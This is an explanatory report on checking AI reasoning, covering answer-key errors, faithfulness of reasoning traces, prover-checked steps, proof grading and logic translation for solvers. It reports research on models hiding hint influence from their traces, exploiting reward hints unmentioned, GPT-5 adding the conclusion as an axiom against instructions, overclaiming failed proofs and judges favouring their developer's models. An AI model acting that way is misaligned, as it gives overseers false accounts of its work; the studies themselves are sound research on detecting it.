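The argument for marking a model wrong has two premises, that the model's answer differs from the answer key and that the key is right. The conclusion follows from these premises, but if the key is wrong, the argument is unsound, like the one that produced the Robodebt demands. A program can check perfectly whether the answer differs from the key, but this check doesn't establish whether the key is right.

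Suppose a model agrees with the answer key on a share s of the questions, and the key is wrong on a share e. Where the key is wrong, answers that agree with it are also wrong and answers that disagree may be right, so the model's true share of correct answers can be anywhere from s − e to s + e, within the limits of 0 and 100 per cent. If the key is wrong on 10 per cent of the questions, a model that scores 70 per cent may be right on anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and a model that scores 65 per cent may be more accurate.

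The effect is worst near the top of the scale, where a higher score can be evidence of worse mathematics. With the same key, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90 per cent. A model that scores 95 per cent must have reproduced at least half of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the answers were in its training data or because it makes the same errors as the people who wrote the key.

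Checking a random sample of the answer key puts an upper limit on e. If experts rework 100 randomly chosen questions and find no errors, the rule of 3/n gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of the stored answers are wrong. The experts must also be free to conclude that a question has no answer, because reworking the six-pair river crossing only to find a better list of moves would never have revealed that it has no solution.

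## Written reasoning: are the steps valid, and did they produce the answer?

A program with a correct answer key can mark final answers reliably. But a reasoning model also writes a reasoning trace, and many people read it to decide whether to trust the answer. They assume that the written steps are valid and that the trace is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Either assumption can be false while the other is true, as in the example of the library's borrowers.

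| Steps valid? | Trace faithful? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model derives "Ann may borrow" from her membership and the lending rule, and writes this down |
| yes | no | The model says that Ann may borrow because the user seems to expect it, and writes the same derivation |
| no | yes | The model infers from "Dan may borrow" that he is a member, and writes this down |
| no | no | The model says that Dan is a member because the user hinted at it, and writes the same invalid inference |

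The traces in the top two rows are identical. A reader who has the premises can see that the steps are valid, but the text doesn't show whether those steps led to the answer. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer, or measure what goes on inside the network.

### A right answer with an invalid step

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, print a logic problem with four premises:

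1. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
2. If Candy stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
3. Hattie has moral courage.
4. Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model has to label the statement "Hattie does not gain community respect" true or false. Premises 1, 3 and 4 show that it is false. The following trace is an invented example of what a model might write.

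| Step | Conclusion | Cites | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hattie stands up for her principles | premises 3 and 4 | yes |
| 2 | Hattie gains community respect | premise 2 and step 1 | no, premise 2 is about Candy |
| 3 | The statement is false | step 2 | yes |

A program that compares only final answers would give this trace full marks. The answer is correct despite the invalid step because premise 1 happens to establish for Hattie what premise 2 establishes for Candy. Without premise 1, the same trace would reach a conclusion that does not follow from the remaining premises.

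Errors in real traces can be harder to spot. In one trace that Chen and colleagues describe, the model established that a man called Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. It then concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which is natural to assume but was not in the premises.

### Rewarding steps that a prover accepts

Training that rewards only right answers doesn't discourage such steps. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 769 logic problems in several ways.

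In their own method, PRoSFI, the model first reasons in English and then summarises its reasoning as a list of steps. Each entry gives a label, the premises or earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five), the conclusion as a formula, and the name of the inference rule. A program converts each entry into a separate problem for an automatic prover, which checks whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises and steps. A right answer earns 1 point if the prover accepts every step and 0.3 if it doesn't. A wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1, and anything else earns nothing.

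The model therefore never has to write a formal proof. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding complete Lean proofs, but on the hard problems only 14 per cent of the outputs earned the full reward.

| Training rewarded | Hard problems: right answer | Hard problems: right answer and valid steps | Extra-hard problems: right answer | Extra-hard problems: right answer and valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
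| final answers only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| checked steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0 per cent of the hard problems correctly, and 9.0 per cent correctly with valid steps. Rewarding final answers doubled its accuracy, but about three quarters of its right answers on these problems had faulty reasoning. With PRoSFI, less than a fifth did, and accuracy was no lower.

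The figures for valid steps come from the judgments of another language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The prover's verdicts would not have been enough, because it checks only the summary, which may leave out steps in the English reasoning. To assess how reliable the judge was, Chen and colleagues read ten outputs from each of two trained models themselves.

| What they found | Trained on final answers only | Trained with PRoSFI |
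|---|---|---|
| Invalid deductions | 8 | 5 |
| A misread premise | 1 | 0 |
| Minor slips only | 0 | 2 |
| No errors | 1 | 3 |

The judge's verdicts were correct for all ten outputs in the first group and slightly too strict for the second. Ten outputs are too few to compare the two methods, because a gap this large in PRoSFI's favour would appear by chance about one time in six even if both were equally prone to invalid deductions. The judge's verdicts cover far more outputs and are better evidence that the method helps. But half of the PRoSFI outputs that people read still contained an invalid deduction, even though training had rewarded the model for steps that a prover accepted.

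The problems were also easier than most real ones. Each premise came with a ready-made formula, so the model did not have to translate it. Chen and colleagues also left out every problem whose correct answer was "uncertain", so the model was never trained on premises that neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

### Naming the premises and the rule

An answer is "proof-carrying" if it includes everything someone else needs to check it. In *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models write each step as two premises, one rule and one conclusion. A program derives every conclusion the rules allow from those premises and compares them with the model's conclusion. It also checks that the conclusion of the first step reappears as a premise of the second.

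What a passed check means depends on the rules. Li and colleagues chose Non-Axiomatic Logic, which its inventor designed for uncertain and incomplete knowledge. It has a rule of deduction, but also a rule of induction, which leads from "sparrows are birds" and "sparrows are singers" to "birds are singers". A logician would call that step invalid. The logic makes up for this by attaching two numbers to every statement. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for a statement and w⁻ the amount against it, then

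frequency = w⁺ / (w⁺ + w⁻) and confidence = (w⁺ + w⁻) / (w⁺ + w⁻ + 1).

Three observations for a statement and one against it give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. A passed check therefore shows that the model followed the rules, which is roughly what Lawrence and Maasch mean by a valid process, but not that true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

Li and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 100 examples each and tested them on two-step problems. Even when they combined the best steps from three models, in many settings the models gave acceptable answers to fewer than a fifth of the problems under fairly lenient marking. The models were very small and had very little training, so larger ones might do much better.

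The other weakness is that the program can't trace the premises back to the text of the problem, and larger models would not fix this. A model could invent a premise and reason from it without error. Li and colleagues have the user accept or reject each premise, which they admit is inconvenient.

### Longer problems, fewer valid traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) could check both the steps and where their inputs came from, because a program had generated the problems and recorded which quantities each one depends on. In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine). The marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, so 21 manatees. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. A correct trace adds glands and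 ilea to get the organs per manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees.

A trace that instead adds manatees and ilea gets the same sum, because there are 21 of each, and reaches the right answer. The checker rejects it because the number of manatees does not belong in that sum. Citing the premise that the two numbers are equal could repair this step, so a lenient human marker might pass some traces that the checker fails.

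Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch using only correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations needed | Right answers, out of 4,096 | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces in the bottom row, 352 failed because the program could not parse them, which may be only a formatting problem. Another 384 are more worrying. They were well formed and their arithmetic was correct, but they did not fit the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantities. These traces make up 16 per cent of the right answers, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed their errors.

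One can't apply these percentages to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger and learn from very different data, but the trend is harder to dismiss. Right answers were excellent evidence of valid traces on problems like those in training, and became much poorer evidence as the problems grew longer.

### Marking proofs written in prose

No program can check an ordinary mathematical proof in this way, so people have to mark it. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of such marking for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. Eleven models each attempted every problem four times. Four markers with olympiad experience drew up a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them marked each solution independently.

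The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5 per cent, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The markers recorded the first error in each failed solution, most often a faulty or unjustified step. Some models left a crucial step unproved, labelling it "trivial". The models almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

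Some errors seemed to come from training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. For example, the model QwQ correctly worked out that the solutions to a problem were all the even numbers, but then gave its final answer as "2".

Petrov and colleagues also had language models mark the solutions, giving them a marking scheme and a correct solution. Two of the three gave marks that were far too high. Claude 3.7 gave o1-pro 21.0 points, while the human markers had given it 1.2. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

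Both the proofs and the marking have improved greatly since then. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the marking process for that olympiad, which used a jury of three language models followed by a human review of every solution. The table compares the marks.

| Marked by | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
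| Human reviewers (final mark) | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

All three judges marked the nearly perfect proofs accurately, but Gemini and Claude were too generous with the weaker ones, both their own and others'. A single judge can therefore be reliable on good proofs and still pass bad ones. The jury's close agreement with the final marks is encouraging, but if the reviewers saw the jury's marks before deciding their own, that may explain part of the agreement.

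Official juries can independently check written reasoning. In 2025, the Putnam competition's jury marked machine-written solutions, and a system built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

Machine-checked proofs need no graders, but models are still much worse at writing them than at writing proofs in prose. GPT-5.5 proved only 17 per cent of 41 recent research results in Lean on a modest budget.

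### Hints that change the answer

A jury that finds no fault in a proof has established nothing about how the model arrived at it. The usual test of faithfulness plants a cause that the experimenter knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, so that the hint presumably caused the change.
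4. Read the trace to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to the questions, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features regularly influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations gave other reasons.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning trace only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions were evidently not due to lack of space. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned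 this in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second judging method gave 82.6 per cent overall, and the two methods differed sharply on some hints.

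| The hint claims that | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
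| somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and accepted any trace that contained one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor and then describes the answer as independently reached would pass the search but should fail Claude's test. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but only about half included a statement that his opinion mattered.

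Small changes in the experiment can change the result substantially. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the figure in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. The percentages are useful for comparing models within one study, but they don't measure the share of a model's traces that are faithful.

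Young also searched the traces and the final replies separately for words related to the hint. About 87.5 per cent of the traces contained such words, compared with 28.6 per cent of the replies. He concludes that models suppress the information. That may be right, but a short reply omits most of the trace anyway, so the gap alone does not show concealment. Still, a user who sees only the reply usually will not learn of the hint.

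A trace can also omit the hint without being unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions the objection that such a trace may be accurate but incomplete, because the model could write only a limited amount. Conversely, a trace that acknowledges the hint may misreport everything else, since the experiment tests only the cause that the researcher planted.

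Newer experiments try to avoid artificial hints. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that in every model tested, the model's own values shifted its answers without being mentioned in the trace. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures how well a trace helps predict a model's behaviour. A second model reads the first model's answer and trace for one question, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar one. If a trace gives Ann's membership as the reason she may borrow, the second model should expect a different answer once her membership has lapsed. If the first model still answers that she may borrow, the trace was misleading.

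### When the task requires the trace

The hint experiments are limited because a model can copy option C from a hint without writing anything, so its answer needn't depend on the trace. Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that traces remain informative where the task requires them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the point by saying that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This matters for safety because a model that needs many written steps to plan something harmful could not easily keep the plan out of its trace.

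On the manatee problems, the written steps helped produce the answers. When a problem had 15 operations, models that Puduppully and colleagues had trained to write correct traces were right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 24.7 per cent for models trained to give only the answer.

But a trace can be useful without being readable. The same researchers trained another model on traces in which the words and symbols in the first 30 per cent of the sentences were randomly shuffled. The model learned to write similar traces, and although none passed the checker, it solved 74.9 per cent of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without a trace. The intact sentences at the end presumably helped, but no reader could have followed the reasoning from the beginning. So Von Arx's point supports the claim that necessary traces carry information, but it does not guarantee that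 a person can read all of it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a different experiment, which inserted sentences directly into a model's trace, such as a reason for leaving Einstein out of its answer. The insertions affected the output, but the models did not disclose this in their explanations. Reading the trace is therefore a better way to learn why a model answered as it did than asking the model afterwards.

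People who monitor AI systems may not need full faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between the computation and the trace (faithfulness) from the link between the trace and a monitor's verdict (monitorability). A monitor might catch every case of cheating in a test even if nobody has verified that the traces are faithful. But if a simple rule applied only to the final answers does equally well, the test has not shown that reading the traces helps.

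### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research studies the activity inside a network instead of its output. One of its tools is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from the internal activity at a given moment. Suppose a trace of 100 sentences compares four options and chooses C at the end. If a probe can predict C from the activity after the tenth sentence, the comparison in the other 90 sentences probably did not determine the answer.

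Researchers found this pattern in 2026 and called it "Reasoning Theater". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models they probed settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. The later steps may still be valid, and may even be a sensible check of the answer, but the model did not use them to reach it.

A probe can show that a model contains information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. An early leaning might also have changed if a later step had gone differently. To establish a cause, researchers have to intervene. The study of belief bias did this by adding the internal pattern for "true", which changed models' verdicts on arguments and is stronger evidence than a probe's prediction. Another method makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a single written step, then checks whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language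 Models with Varied Explanations* compares this kind of measure with ones based on changing the text. It finds that the two are related, but that the gains from training a model to improve on one do not carry over equally in both directions.

None of these methods produces a complete list of the internal steps to compare with the written ones. They test one cause, step or moment at a time. They also require access to the network's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so independent researchers studying the leading commercial models mostly have to rely on experiments with the text.

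## Language models that translate text into logic for a solver

When nobody can tell which steps led a language model to its answer, another program can do the reasoning instead. The model only translates the text into formulas, and a solver such as Z3 works out what follows from them. Logicians can prove that the solver's method is sound, but that proof does not cover the translation.

The best-known early systems of this kind, Logic-LM and LINC, date from 2023. According to An, Bayless and colleagues in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Logic-LM handled bad translations by letting the model revise its formulas, while LINC had one model translate each problem several times, ran the theorem prover Prover9 on every version, and took the most common verdict.

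### A rule with the wrong boundary

Suppose a staff handbook states that employees may claim travel costs after a year. Eve has just completed her twelfth month, and the company intends the rule to include employees who have completed exactly twelve months. If m is the number of completed months, the correct formula is "an employee may claim if and only if m ≥ 12", but the language model writes m > 12.

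| Completed months | May claim, if the rule is m ≥ 12 | May claim, if the rule is m > 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | no | no |
| 12 | yes | no |
| 13 | yes | yes |

The solver uses the wrong formula and Eve's twelve months to derive that she may not claim. Every step is valid, but the formula states a rule that the company never made. If a chatbot had correctly told Eve that she could claim, the solver would reject its answer. Since m counts whole months, it stays at twelve for a month, and the company would wrongly refuse every employee during that month.

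The wording alone doesn't determine whether the translator should use ">" or "≥". In the British Nationality Act, "after" includes the day on which the Act came into force, so a translator who always used ">" for "after" would get that rule wrong too. The translator also chooses to write "if and only if", because the handbook only covers when employees may claim. From "if m ≥ 12, the employee may claim", it would not follow that somebody with eleven months may not claim.

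Tests can easily miss such an error. A test on an employee with six months' service, or on one with three years, gives the same verdict under both formulas. *LeanGuard* (2026) mentions research on training a model to detect wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

A solver rejects malformed formulas, but most wrong translations are well formed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 96.1 per cent of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, were well formed, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the right meaning. For a logic of events over time, more than 90 per cent were well formed and 44 to 86 per cent were right, depending on how the system handled ambiguity. Stronger models do better on single sentences. In the LogicSkills test, o3 correctly formalised 94 per cent of those in ordinary English. At that rate, if errors are independent,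 the chance of translating a 20-sentence policy without a mistake is only 29 per cent.

### Axioms added to make a proof work

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could also succeed by adding whatever axiom the proof needs. Lean would accept the result, just as it accepts a theorem about a placeholder for the zeta function. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether models do this. It defines "formalisation gaming" as an unfaithful translation that makes possible a proof that a faithful translation would not allow. This definition requires no judgement about what the model intended.

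GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each received 303 problems in English, 203 from a collection called FOLIO and 100 from one called Multi-LogiEval. The model had to translate the premises and conclusion into Lean, then try to prove the conclusion or its negation. If the code didn't compile, the model saw the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Kim and colleagues compared four conditions and ran each three times:

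- One pass, free: the model writes the axioms and proof together and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain".
- One pass, directed: the researchers tell the model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", and it may report failure.
- One pass, nudged: the same, but with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and no example of a reported failure.
- Two stages: the model first writes the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. It then receives these along with the English text and has to supply the proof without changing them.

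Claude Opus 4.5 compared the model's axioms with the English premises in three kinds of suspicious cases. In the first, the code compiled but came with a wrong answer of "true" or "false". In the second, the model proved both a conclusion and its negation, which consistent axioms don't allow. In the third, which applied only to the two-stage condition, the second stage changed the axioms from the first. Claude Opus 4.5 also examined a sample of correct answers.

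| Model, on FOLIO | One pass (free): all answers correct | One pass (free): "true" or "false" answers correct | Two stages: all answers correct | Two stages: "true" or "false" answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.3% | 93.8% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% | 78.2% |

In the one-pass conditions, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When they told a model to prove the wrong answer, it usually reported failure. Claude classified 124 wrong answers from these conditions and found that only 29 involved unfaithful axioms. The hint in the nudged condition may have made unfaithful axioms more common, since they were involved in 17 of the 49 errors there, compared with 12 of the 75 in the other two conditions.

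A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so the 95 wrong answers with supposedly faithful axioms need an explanation. Flawed problems may account for some of them, since eight FOLIO problems had a wrong label or contradictory premises. In one story, James both works in the lab and does not, so a faithful translation lets a model prove anything. Claude may also have missed some bad translations.

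Separating the two stages produced more unfaithful axioms. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, although it was told not to. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. These additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof without them.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first. In one problem, the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs a rule that links winning at a place to winning at the games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made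 it identical to the conclusion. This made the proof trivial, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer, "true".

A simple program can block GPT-5's additions by comparing the two versions of the axioms and rejecting any change. That check would miss DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because its axioms never changed. Its answer was also right, and Claude did not flag the mistranslation. When people checked 50 of Claude's verdicts, they found six errors that it had missed. The study therefore shows only that the kinds of gaming it could detect were rare in one pass, for two models. The two-stage design may also have encouraged GPT-5's additions, since the model could not go back and repair a poor translation.

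Translations also varied between runs. The premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about somebody in one run and about everybody in another. Comparing several translations would expose this kind of error.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that makes such comparisons. Automated Reasoning checks tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds. An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Amazon Web Services, describe how it works:

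1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
2. People can review the rules in a simplified English that the program generates from templates. The service also warns of contradictory rules and generates test cases. This review is optional.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises P, such as the customer's age, and a conclusion C. By default, the service uses three translations and continues only if all of them agree.
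4. A solver compares P and C with the policy rules, M.

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | the premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | M and P together ⊨ ¬C | the answer is false if the premises are true |
| Valid | M and P together ⊨ C | the answer follows |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | the answer could be true or false |

The service tests for these in order. If it tested for "valid" first, contradictory premises would make every answer valid, because anything follows from a contradiction. "Satisfiable" is the right verdict on Ben because the library has no information about him.

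In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 per cent tax applies to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can afford to visit in the low season, and it answers that she can't. The obvious calculation supports this answer. Taking 40 per cent off $37.50 leaves $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and the tax brings it to $35.75.

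But the policy also lets visitors pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value. Using credits reduces the discount to 25 per cent, so the fee is $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125. She can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, her total is $35.34, six cents under her budget. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

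Comparing translations of the answer would not help Eve, because the error is in the policy rules. Three models could correctly translate "Eve has completed twelve months, so she may claim", and the solver would still mark it invalid. Someone has to notice the wrong boundary during the review or include an employee with exactly twelve months among the test cases. An and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing many interacting rules is hard. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) raises a similar concern about software, arguing that developers who casually let a model write their code are unlikely to bring the rigour needed to take part in formal checking.

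In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, says that two of the field's biggest challenges are translating text into logic correctly and getting people to agree on what their rules mean. No solver can settle such disagreements, though a review can expose them.

### What Amazon's 99 per cent measures

Cook also says that the service can "verify accuracy by up to 99%". An and colleagues report a similar figure for what they call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the service approves a wrong answer. On one test with 1,689 decisions, the results were as follows.

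| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer does follow from the policy | 169 | 962 |
| Answer does not follow | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers, which gives a soundness of 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. A service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure. A customer who reads an approved answer would want to know how often approved answers are wrong, which was 10 times in 179, or 5.6 per cent. The service also approved only 14.9 per cent of the answers that did follow, and about 42 per cent of all its decisions were right.

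An and colleagues chose this measure because they consider a wrong approval much worse than a missed one. Approving a large share of the correct answers is a secondary goal. Their comparison with simpler methods shows the drawback of this caution.

| Method | Soundness | Approved answers that were right | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
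| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, no solver | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| The same, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

Answers that the full service approved were right slightly more often than those that Claude approved with extended thinking, but with only 179 approvals, the difference could easily be chance. Claude approved nearly four times as many of the right answers, so the higher soundness of Amazon's service comes largely from approving fewer answers. The service also shows the formulas and rules behind each verdict, so a reviewer can check them. Amazon's researchers ran this comparison. A customer's policy may be easier or harder to translate than the test documents.

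### Soundness and completeness as rates

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses both logical terms as names for rates. The paper tests models that write reports on chest X-rays. A report lists findings, such as a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, and then gives diagnoses, such as fluid around the lung. A language model turns the findings into yes-or-no facts, and Z3 checks which diagnoses follow from these facts and a set of medical rules. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules, and clinicians corrected them. Under the closed-world assumption, any finding that the report doesn't mention counts as absent.

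Singh and colleagues define soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support, and completeness as the share of supported diagnoses that the report states. In an invented report, the findings support four diagnoses and the report states three:

| Diagnosis | Do the findings support it? | Does the report state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | yes | yes |
| Enlarged heart | yes | yes |
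| Collapsed lung | yes | no |
| Fluid in the lung | yes | no |
| Pneumonia | no | yes |

Two of the three diagnoses in the report are supported, so soundness is 2/3, or 67 per cent. The report includes two of the four supported diagnoses, so completeness is 2/4, or 50 per cent.

The study's published soundness and completeness scores don't seem to follow these definitions. Recalculating them from its other figures suggests that the study divided the errors by all the diagnoses checked, including those neither supported nor stated. Amazon calculates soundness this way. If the invented report had nine more diagnoses that were neither supported nor stated, for 14 in all, its soundness would be 1 − 1/14, or 93 per cent, and its completeness 1 − 2/14, or 86 per cent. The study reports the values that fit the stated definitions as "precision" and "recall".

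| Model | Published "soundness" | Stated diagnoses with support | Published "completeness" | Supported diagnoses stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 98.1% | 78.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 95.6% | 47.5% | 83.9% | 20.0% |

More than half of Llava-Vicuna-7B's diagnoses lacked support in its own findings, although its published soundness score was over 95 per cent. Singh and colleagues set a soundness target of 99 per cent for safety-critical use. Qwen3-VL-8B's published score meets that target, but no model meets it when soundness is calculated using the stated definition.

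Both formulas give a rate, which describes one collection of cases. A theorem that a proof system is sound applies to every derivation in the system, including those nobody has carried out, and a single counterexample would refute it. Amazon's figure of 99.4 per cent includes ten counterexamples and may change with the next set of questions. Z3's method can be sound in the logician's sense while a report that it checks is "sound" at a rate of 67 per cent.

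The solver can also filter reports by deleting every diagnosis that the findings don't support. The remaining diagnoses may still be wrong about the patient. If a model reports a blunted angle that isn't in the image, for example, the solver will keep the diagnosis that follows from it. Singh and colleagues compared the filtered diagnoses with the labels in two large X-ray collections. Filtering raised the share of stated diagnoses that matched the labels by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, depending on the model and collection. It also removed some correct diagnoses, lowering the share of labelled diagnoses that the reports included by 1 to 9 points.

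Singh and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on accurate findings, a correct translation and correct medical rules. They rely on radiologists to check the findings. Experts examined 100 of the translations and found no errors. If the sample was random, the rule of three (3/n) puts the error rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

### A model that supplies truth values

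Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, start with existing formulas and use the language model to judge whether simple statements such as "Valium is a sedative" are true, rather than to translate text into logic. The model's judgments supply the interpretation, in the logical sense, of the formulas.

The system asks the model two separate questions about each statement, whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it.

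| Can verify? | Can refute? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | contradictory (a "glut") |
| no | no | unknown (a "gap") |

In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the claim is accurate only from a European point of view.

Gluts were common in Allen and colleagues' tests, where leading models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the answers put to them. To avoid explosion, Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about Valium implies nothing about unrelated drugs. Some familiar inferences are not valid in this logic. For example, if Fay or Gus has a book and Fay does not have it, it follows in classical logic that Gus has it. This doesn't follow in the paraconsistent logic, because "Fay has it" might be both true and false.

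Allen and colleagues prove two theorems about a set of premises Γ and a conclusion φ:

- Soundness: if the rules derive φ from Γ, then φ is true in every model-supplied interpretation that makes all of Γ true.
- Completeness: if φ is true in every such interpretation, then the rules can derive φ from Γ.

The proofs are short. The system stores the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it, so the verdicts form a fixed table of truth values, like any other interpretation in this logic. Conversely, any such table could serve as the stored verdicts. The two kinds of interpretation therefore match, so existing theorems about the logic also apply when the model supplies the verdicts.

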